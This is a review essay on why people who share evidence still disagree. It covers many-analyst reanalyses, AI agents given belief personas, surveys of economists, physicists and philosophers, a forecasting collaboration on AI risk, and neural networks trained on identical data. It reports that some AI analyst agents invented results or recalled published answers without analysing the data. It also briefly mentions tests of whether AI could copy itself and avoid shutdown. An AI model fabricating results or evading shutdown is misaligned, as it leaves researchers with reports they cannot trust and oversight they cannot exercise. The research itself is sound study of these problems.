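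In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no need to correct their conclusions. They point out that they had already acknowledged the small sample. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which they take as a sign that the checks may be biased.

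This last point is weak because critics may mostly check studies they already doubt, and critics who often find errors can still be right about a particular one. Checking the code should settle whether the 80 data points belong in the analysis. The other two objections are harder to settle because they concern the kind of choice that divided the original teams. With only nine anti-immigration teams, four teams can easily determine whether the result is significant. It seems plausible that politics influenced the estimates, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

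### A hundred published studies

Organisers of many-analyst studies may choose questions they expect to divide people. To get a more typical picture, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and a large group of collaborators took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave the original data to at least five researchers per claim. The 504 resulting analyses are reported in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).

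In 74% of the reanalyses, the researcher reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers agreed much more than those in the immigration experiment did.

More than half of the new analysts agreed with the original claim in 80 of the 100 studies, but all of them did in only 34. That is still more than the roughly 22% we would expect if each of five analyses had a separate 74% chance of confirming the claim. The disagreements were therefore probably concentrated in certain studies, and other claims were fairly secure.

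The analysts agreed less about the size of effects. Aczel and colleagues compared sizes using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original studies. This might be because the original researchers favoured analyses that gave large effects, or because the new analysts favoured ones that gave smaller effects.

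Analysts confirmed claims from experiments 13 percentage points more often than claims from observational studies, perhaps because an experiment leaves fewer decisions to the analyst. Analysts who rated their own statistical skills highly agreed with the original studies no more often than others. This makes it less likely that incompetence explains the differences, although self-ratings are not a very good test of competence.

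Aczel and colleagues could have underestimated how much analysts normally disagree. They excluded studies whose original results they couldn't reproduce, and the new analysts had read the original papers and might have copied some of the methods. But they could have overestimated the disagreement if some analysts wanted to find something new.

### Language models as analysts

These experiments take months or years with people. Computer scientists have recently repeated them with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. Researchers can run an agent hundreds of times, changing only what it is told to believe.

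In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents running on two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The agents analyzed three datasets: the red cards, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a long-running American survey about politics and television news. Every agent working on a dataset had to estimate the same quantity.

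The researchers also gave each agent one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. They told agents with the fourth persona to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, within normal practice, and encouraged agents with the fifth to search for support much more aggressively.

In early trials, some agents invented their results, and others apparently recalled the published answer about red cards instead of analysing the data. The researchers then had another language model check every run to catch these problems. It accepted 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). It rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to look for support, but only about a fifth of the others.

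Even the runs that passed gave widely different results, and on the television survey they differed in the direction of the effect. The personas also affected the results. Agents with the most aggressive instructions supported the hypothesis more often than those told it was implausible, by 34 percentage points on the television survey and 66 on the programming trial. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect on its own.

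Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's answer. This result fits Auspurg and Brüderl's view that a more precise task reduces disagreement, although telling analysts which method to use doesn't show that the method is right.

Agents given the same instructions can also reach different results. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a task involving government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, and ran each combination of settings ten times. The estimated slopes sometimes differed in sign as well as size, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Many of the differences came from routine decisions, such as how to handle missing names. In most runs, the relationship was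 not statistically significant, so the practical disagreement was smaller than the spread of slopes might suggest.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, asked whether a belief alone could change an agent's findings. They tested agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four questions, about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas with short statements of belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result.

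Each agent tried statistical models ten at a time, looking at the results after each batch, until it had tried 100. It then chose one to report. With 20 agents for each persona, this produced 160 reports.

On all four questions, the final reports tended to favour the agents' assigned beliefs. On immigration, the average gap between the two personas was 0.020, about 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for the human teams. They took the human gap from Borjas and Breznau's work, so the dispute over those results affects this comparison. They then shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection with people's attitudes, and the gap fell to 0.008. The remaining gap cannot be explained as a reasonable interpretation of weak evidence in the light of existing beliefs, because the shuffled data contained no evidence about the question.

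After the first ten models, agents with opposite beliefs had nearly the same results. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. In one pair of runs, both agents found that higher immigration went with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent treated it as possibly due to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response would be sensible, much as the Stanford students could often find a real flaw in the study they disliked.

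This may also explain why beliefs mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. An agent that has to search through 100 models has many chances to stop checking when it sees a result it expected.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the results above include only those. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and a majority found no major error in 31 of them. But the human reviewers often disagreed about which analyses were sound, and they saw only a summary of each, as readers of a published paper usually do. "No major error" therefore means that nothing looked badly wrong, and the analyses may still differ in quality.

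Miao and colleagues propose a number, the *m*-value, to show how unusual a reported result is. They collect the results of many acceptable analyses by AI agents and calculate

*m* = 2 × the share of those results at least as extreme as the reported one, on the same side

If 1% of the agents' results are at least as negative as yours, your *m*-value is 0.02. A *p*-value measures how often chance alone would give a result this extreme in new samples if the analysis stayed the same. One anti-immigration team reported a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, so its *p*-value would be tiny, but its *m*-value was 0.03. Overall, 13.5% of the human results were in the outermost 5% of the agents' results.

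The *m*-value is useful for spotting that somebody may have picked a convenient analysis, but less useful for deciding which analysis is right. It depends on what AI agents tend to try, and a careful researcher who notices a problem that most agents miss will also get an unusual result.

### Finding the choices that matter

Simple lists of the human teams' choices explained hardly any of the variation in their immigration results. The agents' results were easier to predict. Miao and colleagues trained a program on 4,392 of their agents' analyses. When given one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the program could use the choices alone to identify which was which about 92% of the time. How the agents measured immigration and which countries they included were among the most useful predictors. The human results may be harder to predict because people make more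 kinds of choice and there are far fewer human analyses to learn from.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) used language models, with people checking the results, to extract every decision from the existing code of 204 of Bertran and colleagues' runs on the red-card data and 19 of the original human teams. They didn't start from a fixed list of choices.

Most of the choices came up in only a few analyses. To find the important ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options for each choice. They squared the share of analyses that took each option, added the squares and divided 1 by the total. An even split between two options gives 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a 90-10 split gives 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, because nearly everyone agrees. Only 17 choices had an effective number above 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses.

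Those 17 choices predicted about 26% of the variation in whether an AI run found support for bias, but only about 3% of the variation in the size of its estimate. The most influential choice was how to calculate the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. Two analysts can therefore find almost the same difference between players and still disagree about whether it is large enough to rule out chance.

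Readers often can't see these decisions. The AI agents' written reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions that Balaji and colleagues found in the code, and the human teams' reports mentioned about 53%. Two scientists who read the same published papers may therefore both wrongly think they know how the analysts got their results.

### More data and different values

More data of the same kind would not remove all of this disagreement. If one team measures immigration by the number of foreign-born residents and another by yearly arrivals, surveying a million more people will make both estimates more precise without making them equal. On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues found that the range covering 95% of their agents' estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval, which allows for sampling error in a single analysis. Aczel and colleagues found no sign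 that larger samples made analysts agree more.

But different data might help a lot. Researchers could follow attitudes in towns before and after immigrants arrived, and compare them with similar towns where none did. They could also agree in advance on which result would count against each side. The experiments kept the data fixed to isolate the effect of analysts' choices, so they didn't test whether the analysts would still disagree after years of collecting new evidence. They do show that competent people can reach different answers from a finite set of ambiguous data, even to a factual question.

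These experiments also don't refute Uniqueness. Its defenders can say that an ideal analyst would consider every reasonable model and be as uncertain as the whole set of results requires. On this view, the teams disagreed because each had looked at only a small part of what the data could show. In the immigration experiment, the organisers revealed everyone's results and then let teams change their preferred models and submit new conclusions, but no team did. They may have thought their own methods were better, or just wanted to be finished.

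None of the analysts had to say what anyone ought to do. Two teams could agree that immigration reduces support for the welfare state and still disagree about whether governments should admit fewer immigrants or do more to defend welfare. A student who came to believe that executions deter murder could also think the state has no right to carry them out.

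## Surveys and structured debates among people who share evidence

Economists in the same field read the same journals and argue about the same studies, so they share far more evidence than most people who disagree about policy. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people usually disagree about economic policy because they predict different consequences. If he was right, economists who agree about the consequences should mostly support the same policies.

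### Economists on facts, values and policies

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this by surveying specialists at 40 leading American universities. They received answers from 65 labour economists and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. Each economist rated several policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour) and estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose. They also answered four questions about values, including how they would trade efficiency against equality.

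Policy views correlated much more strongly with values than with estimates. The table gives the median correlation for each kind of pair, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. A correlation of 0 means two answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means either answer perfectly predicts the other.

| Pair of answers | Labour economists | Public economists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values and policy views | 0.53 | 0.35 |
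| Estimates and policy views | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Estimates and the policies they should affect in theory | 0.19 | 0.15 |

For example, the median labour economist thought that a 10% increase in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from no effect to a 3% loss. These estimates explained only 2.5% of the variation in support for a higher minimum wage, while values explained about 51%. Adding the estimates to the values did not improve the prediction. On a values scale from 0 to 100, an economist 10 points further to the left typically gave the policy about 11 more points of support.

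Economists' estimates did matter to their views on some policies. Those who blamed more of the pay gap between men and women on discrimination were less supportive of abolishing affirmative action, even after Fuchs and his colleagues adjusted for values. On whether states should take over school funding from local governments, estimates of the effect on test scores explained 24% of the variation in economists' views, while values explained 11%.

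The survey probably understates how much the estimates matter, because economists may have interpreted the questions differently, which would weaken any correlation with policy views. But even if half the variation in the labour economists' estimates were noise of this kind, correcting for it would raise the typical correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.25. A harder problem is that the answers about values may depend on beliefs about facts. Someone who thinks redistribution does great damage to the economy might, for that reason, say they care little about equality. Fuchs and colleagues doubt that this explains their results but admit it is difficult to test.

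The economists were also too sure of their estimates. For each one, they gave a range that they were 95% confident contained the true value. On a typical question, 29% of the labour economists' ranges and 22% of the public economists' ranges left out the median estimate. The main exception was the effect of unions on wages, where only 8% of the ranges left it out and half of the estimates were between 10% and 15%. The economist H. Gregg Lewis had spent years working out why studies of this question disagreed. Fuchs and his colleagues suggest that similar work on other questions might produce more agreement than listing the conflicting results.

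Stefanie Stantcheva found in 2021 that Americans' views on income and estate taxes depended more on what they thought was fair, and on how they saw the government, than on whether they thought taxes harmed the economy. When she showed some respondents short videos, one about who gains and loses from taxes increased support for progressive taxation, but one about economic costs had little effect. So information can change people's views on policy, especially if it concerns something they already care about.

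People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the facts and values behind it. In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 experts on the discount rate, which governments use to compare future benefits with present ones. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at a rate of 1%, but only $52,000 at 3%. The right rate depends partly on how fast the economy will grow and partly on the ethical question of whether benefits matter less just because they come later. The experts disagreed about both, yet more than three-quarters found a rate of 2% acceptable. It is easier to agree that a rate is acceptable than that it is the best one, but governments often need only the weaker agreement.

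### Physicists on what exists

Physicists who disagree about quantum mechanics all use the same equations and nearly always make the same predictions, so varying estimates can't explain their disagreement as they might explain the economists'. In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved the theory, and also invited people at a conference marking its centenary to take part. Just over 1,100 replied. *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of the *Nature* report, gives the results.

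When asked for the best interpretation of quantum mechanics, 36% of respondents chose the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach. Another 17% chose views on which the theory describes only our knowledge, 15% chose Everett's many worlds, 7% chose Bohm's theory and 4% chose spontaneous collapse. Respondents also disagreed about the wave function, which 47% considered just a useful tool, 36% considered real and 8% considered a description of someone's beliefs.

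But only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. The others considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Many people who chose the same interpretation also disagreed about what it implies. Among those who chose Copenhagen, 29% said the wave function is real and 63% said it is only information. So most of these physicists don't seem to be firmly committed to rival accounts of reality. They prefer one account for their work but are not sure it is true, much as van Fraassen would recommend.

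Physicists' choice of interpretation seems to depend on what they work on. Almost half of the experimentalists chose Copenhagen, compared with 33% of the theorists and only 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum physics. The last group has presumably thought hardest about the alternatives, but the survey can't show that this changed their minds, because people who already dislike the textbook account may be more likely to go into foundations.

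Some reasons for choosing an interpretation of quantum mechanics may have nothing to do with evidence. The physicist Renato Renner called the choice "a very deeply emotional thing". But the survey found no clear link between people's choices and their gender or where they had worked, and too few answered a question about religion to settle whether it mattered. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) divides the same answers by career stage and finds a variety of views in every generation. Young physicists don't seem to have reached a consensus that their elders reject.

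It is hard to say whether physicists are slowly converging. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a poll of 33 people at a 2011 conference on the nature of reality, of whom 42% chose Copenhagen and 18% chose many worlds. The numbers are close to those from 2025, but so few people at one such conference are not a good sample of physicists. In *Nature*'s survey, 58% thought that experiments would help decide between the serious interpretations, which would make some of the disagreement temporary.

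### Philosophers

Philosophers have far fewer observations to agree on, but they share a large collection of arguments and examples. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, surveyed philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English. They invited 7,685, and 1,785 completed the survey. Respondents could accept or lean towards a view, and could choose more than one.

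Of the philosophers surveyed, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it. They were more divided about what makes actions right, with 37% favouring virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. They disagreed about this at least as much as about whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, to which 38% said yes and 42% said no.

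About 1,000 of them also answered whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, the central question in the dispute over Uniqueness. About 70% said yes and 19% said no, a clear majority for permissivism. But some of them may have been thinking of ordinary reasonable people rather than ideal reasoners, and even a defender of Uniqueness like Ross might have answered yes in that sense.

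Eleven years of further argument had changed little since the first survey in 2009. To make a fair comparison, Bourget and Chalmers looked at similar departments in both years and counted only people who chose a single answer, so these figures are lower than those above:

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
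| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Abstract objects exist | 39.3% | 37.2% |
| Abstract objects do not exist | 37.7% | 36.7% |

The share of philosophers who gave no single answer on normative ethics rose from 32% to 38%, so if anything they became a little less willing to pick a side. Parfit could reply that he was predicting agreement under ideal conditions, which eleven years in a university department do not provide. But nothing in the survey suggests that the profession is approaching that agreement.

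Specialists sometimes favor a view much more than other philosophers do. Among those who chose either theism or atheism, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. This gap seems more likely to arise because believers are especially keen to study religion than because the people who know the arguments best find them convincing. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data can't show whether the view or the specialism came first.

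The order in which philosophers see particular cases can also affect their judgments about them. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer to both questions and said they would not push the man, 84% said they would switch the trolley if they saw that case first, but only 67% did if they saw the footbridge case first. The order of the cases isn't evidence about right and wrong, so something other than evidence affected at least some of these judgments. Bourget and Chalmers found no clear effect of order among the nine other pairs of related questions they chose in advance.

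### Forecasters who spent weeks arguing

In an adversarial collaboration, unlike a survey, people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran one about the risks of artificial intelligence in April and May 2023. In its forecasting tournament the year before, experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed sharply about threats to humanity, and the institute hoped to learn why.

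Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 22 participants read background material, questioned each other's arguments and estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The "concerned" group consisted of experts on AI or its risks, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Over the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

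By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to get from 0.12% to 20%. Weaker evidence could make the two sides look further apart, even if both interpreted it in the same way. Suppose both groups learned something 10 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. The sceptics' median would rise to only about 1.2%, while the concerned group's would rise to about 71%, so the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 70.

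The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about one of the 20 percentage points between them. This result illustrates the limits of adversarial collaboration, which are the subject of the subtitle of the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025).

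The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement: the participants might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments, or they might have had different expectations about the next few years, different expectations about the more distant future, or different worldviews that affected much more than their views on AI. It found more support for the last two. The sceptics tended to expect the world to change slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning about the future, while the concerned group gave such reasoning more weight. If this is right, the two sides had different evidential standards, in Titelbaum and Kopec's sense, and would probably disagree about other strange new risks too.

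The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that a difference in information can't explain the dispute, because if it did, so much exposure to new information would have changed people's views more. This is a good reason to doubt that either side was just missing a few facts. But a few weeks of reading can't replace an AI researcher's years of experience or a superforecaster's memory of failed predictions. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people.

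The two sides were much closer about the long run. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over that period, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the median estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the danger would arrive and how bad it would be.

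These disagreements did not require the participants to have different values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and similarly traces the disagreements mainly to different beliefs about causes rather than to moral values. Podcast guests rarely say in public that human extinction would be fine, so these debates may hide some differences in values. Still, people who want the same outcome can disagree by a factor of more than 100 about how likely it is.

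### Values in different countries

Economists, physicists and philosophers are unusual people, and many of them went to the same universities. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev studied general populations, using surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022 to test whether the world's values were becoming more alike.

"Worldwide divergence of values" (2024) compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that their values had moved further apart. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality can be justified, and mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike. During the same decades, trade, television and the internet gave people in distant countries far more information in common. This is evidence against the idea that shared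 information produces shared values by itself.

But countries' values can diverge even while changing in the same direction. Suppose acceptance of homosexuality rises from 20% to 80% in one country and from 10% to 30% in another. The gap grows from 10 points to 50, although both populations have become more tolerant, and it would shrink if the second country later caught up. Forty years of divergence therefore don't prove that countries' values will stay apart.

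In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse found much more agreement on a different question, whether cooperative behaviour is morally good. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 passages with such a judgment, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

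Both findings can be true, because people who accept all seven rules may disagree about which matters most. If an official can give a job to her cousin or to a better-qualified stranger, people in one society may think she owes it to her family, while people in another may call hiring the cousin corruption, though both groups think people should help their relatives and be fair to strangers. The seven rules also leave out much of what divides people in the surveys. People who value bravery and honest trade can still either condemn or accept homosexuality.

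The records are also better evidence that a rule is widespread than that it is universal. Curry and his colleagues did not find all seven rules in every society, perhaps because some societies lacked some of them or because no anthropologist wrote them down. But if societies commonly regarded helping relatives or returning favours as bad, the search should have found more than one exception. This result is strong evidence that humans share some very general moral attitudes.

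### Shared culture and unshared evidence

Agreement among 60 societies is weaker evidence if they inherited their rules from common ancestors or copied them from neighbours. If the 60 had taken their rules from six older societies, they would provide only about six independent pieces of evidence. Curry and his colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but no sample can avoid the evolutionary history that all humans share. Street would expect that history to make people everywhere approve of returning favours, whether or not there are any moral truths.

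Philosophers' agreement has a similar weakness. Of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey, 1,430 described their tradition as analytic and 1,004 worked in the United States. A student whose teachers are moral realists may become one because the arguments are good, or because those are the arguments the teachers take seriously. Students who find the discipline's assumptions silly also tend to leave, which can strengthen the agreement. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for differences in gender and specialism between respondents and non-respondents, which changed most results very little, but they could not correct for the views of people who never became philosophers.

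Group loyalty can keep people disagreeing even when both sides see the same evidence. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), Bowes and colleagues who favoured different theories tested whether people's politics predicted how well they updated their beliefs on evidence. Across two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives and people with extreme views were more rigid on some measures, but the effects were tiny. The average difference between conservatives and liberals was about 0.05 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal only about 51% of the time. This is a good reason not to blame political disagreement on one side's stubbornness. It doesn't show that loyalty is harmless, because the comparison would find no difference if both sides were equally loyal to their groups.

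People who disagree may also have less evidence in common than they seem to. A physicist who builds quantum computers and one who studies the foundations of quantum theory have access to the same published papers but read different ones. People in two countries can use the same internet and see almost entirely different things. Some evidence is also hard to share, such as what it is like to be poor or to live under a particular religion. These differences could make a disagreement about facts look like one about values.

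One way to find out is to ask people what would change their minds, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Fuchs and his colleagues did not ask the economists this, but they recommended that future surveys do so. An economist who opposes a higher minimum wage might say she would support it if she learned that nobody would lose their job. Another might say the government should not set wages, whatever the effect on jobs. Both could give the same answer on a scale from 0 to 100, but new evidence about employment could persuade only the first.

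## Machines trained on the same data

Two economists who disagree about the minimum wage have each had decades of experience that the other lacks. Computer scientists can remove this difference by training two neural networks on exactly the same data. A neural network is a program that makes predictions using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. The weights usually start at random values, so researchers can train a network many times and change only the "seed" that generates those values. They can then look inside the trained networks to see whether all of them learned the same thing.

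### Two descriptions of a spring

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained neural networks on simple mechanical systems, such as a weight on a spring, a pendulum and a planet. Each network learned to predict a moving object's acceleration from its position x and velocity y. It first turned x and y into a single number S, using a different function for each system. It then calculated 172 quantities from x, y and the rates at which S changes, multiplied each by a coefficient, and added the results to get the acceleration. The coefficients had to be the same for every system, so they worked like a general law.

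Physicists have two standard ways to get an acceleration from a single function. In the Hamiltonian approach, S is kinetic energy plus potential energy. In the Lagrangian approach, it is kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a spring, in suitable units, the kinetic energy is y²/2 and the potential energy is x²/2, so we have:

Hamiltonian: S = y²/2 + x²/2, and acceleration = −∂S/∂x = −x

Lagrangian: S = y²/2 − x²/2, and acceleration = ∂S/∂x = −x

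Both give the right answer, so data about springs can't favour either. To find out which one a network had learned, Fu and colleagues looked for the mixture of kinetic and potential energy that best matched its S. They called the network Hamiltonian if the two energies had the same sign in this mixture and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs.

Researchers trained 1,000 networks with different seeds and added new systems one at a time. When the networks had seen only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% used the Hamiltonian description. After the researchers added gravity and several systems that obey special relativity, the networks switched to the Lagrangian description. More varied data therefore seem to have settled a choice between descriptions that simple data left open.

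Fu and colleagues admit that the switch is "not extremely surprising". The Hamiltonian approach needs an object's momentum, but they supplied its velocity. Momentum stops being proportional to velocity as an object nears the speed of light, so the Hamiltonian description could no longer fit well. The networks might have behaved differently if the researchers had described the same motions in other coordinates. Training order also mattered, because networks that started with the harder systems relied on a different mix of quantities.

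The researchers also trained 50 networks on each system separately and found that their internal activity was strongly correlated. They conclude that the networks had learned the same theory. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for the simpler systems the activity they compared was mostly the correct acceleration. Activity of that kind would correlate across any networks that predict well, whatever theory they used. Most physicists also regard the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian descriptions as two forms of one theory, so a difference between them isn't a disagreement about what exists.

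### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a more worrying example. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated records of planets orbiting a sun. It then predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.)

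To test whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers invented 100 new tasks and fine-tuned the network on each, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The answers depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies involved, which determine a planet's future in Newton's theory. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from the examples by treating two situations alike when these quantities are alike. This network often gave different answers for very similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

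They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. A separate program then searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five did not mention distance at all. When the researchers trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law, so the search was not at fault.

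The test may be slightly unfair. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so the orbits may not have contained enough information to work out the force. Still, a network that had learned the law of gravity should at least have predicted a force that weakens with distance.

A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that the network learned only what it needed to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, then fine-tuned one to draw the board. It often drew the wrong board, but one that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Bas van Fraassen would say that a scientific theory only needs to fit what we can observe, but he would still want one law of gravity instead of five.

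### What made Newton's law appear

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had recorded positions. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own label, so the network started with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Even after training, it represented space only roughly, and it couldn't compute the force without knowing a planet's distance from the sun.

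Ziming Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary numbers for the coordinates. They also added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. The network then predicted orbits well, but it worked like Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. It used a long record of past positions to work out the ellipse and then continued the curve.

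Newton's account appeared when they let the network see only the two most recent positions. In Newton's mechanics nothing earlier matters, because for a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions determine everything here except the acceleration, which depends on the force. The researchers measured what each network had learned by looking for a weighted sum of its internal numbers that matched either the force or the measurements of the ellipse. The table gives the approximate R² of the best match.

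| Past positions the network could see | Force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer record also made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would have chosen Kepler's account. Kepler's and Newton's accounts agree about these orbits, since Newton's law implies the ellipses, but they would disagree about a planet with two suns, whose path need not be an ellipse. The researchers, not the orbits, determined which account the network learned, because they chose how much of the past to show it. They chose two positions because they already knew Newton's mechanics.

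This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Ziming Liu and colleagues used planets that all orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on position, which is an easier problem. They also showed that the force can be read from the network's internal numbers, but not that the network would use it sensibly in a new task. And they had to know which quantities to look for, which nobody would know for an undiscovered law.

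### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that neural networks converge on a single representation of reality as they become larger and more capable, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. The name comes from Plato's idea that one reality lies behind the many ways things appear.

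The main evidence comes from comparing which things each network represents as similar. Suppose one network receives 1,000 photographs, including one of a lobster, and another receives their captions. We can list the ten items closest to the lobster in each network. If six items are on both lists, the overlap is 60%. Huh and colleagues found that this kind of agreement grows as networks get better.

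Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned how much of this growth is real, since larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. They estimated the scores that random matching of the items would produce, and corrected for them. After the correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement about which items are close neighbours still grew with size, but agreement about the overall arrangement mostly stopped growing. The networks also did not agree about how close those neighbours were.

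Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, similarly argue that the hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, while its evidence supports one of the weakest. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models' representations before and after the models reached a decision. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity was 0.875 before and 0.274 after. So the models seem to represent a question similarly but process it differently. It would be risky to infer from shared representations that two models will reach the same conclusions, let alone the same moral ones.

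### The same text with different later training

Language models get their values, or at least the opinions they express, from two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it to answer questions, first by having it imitate sample answers and then usually by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. If the pretraining text alone settled a model's values, post-training should make little difference to them.

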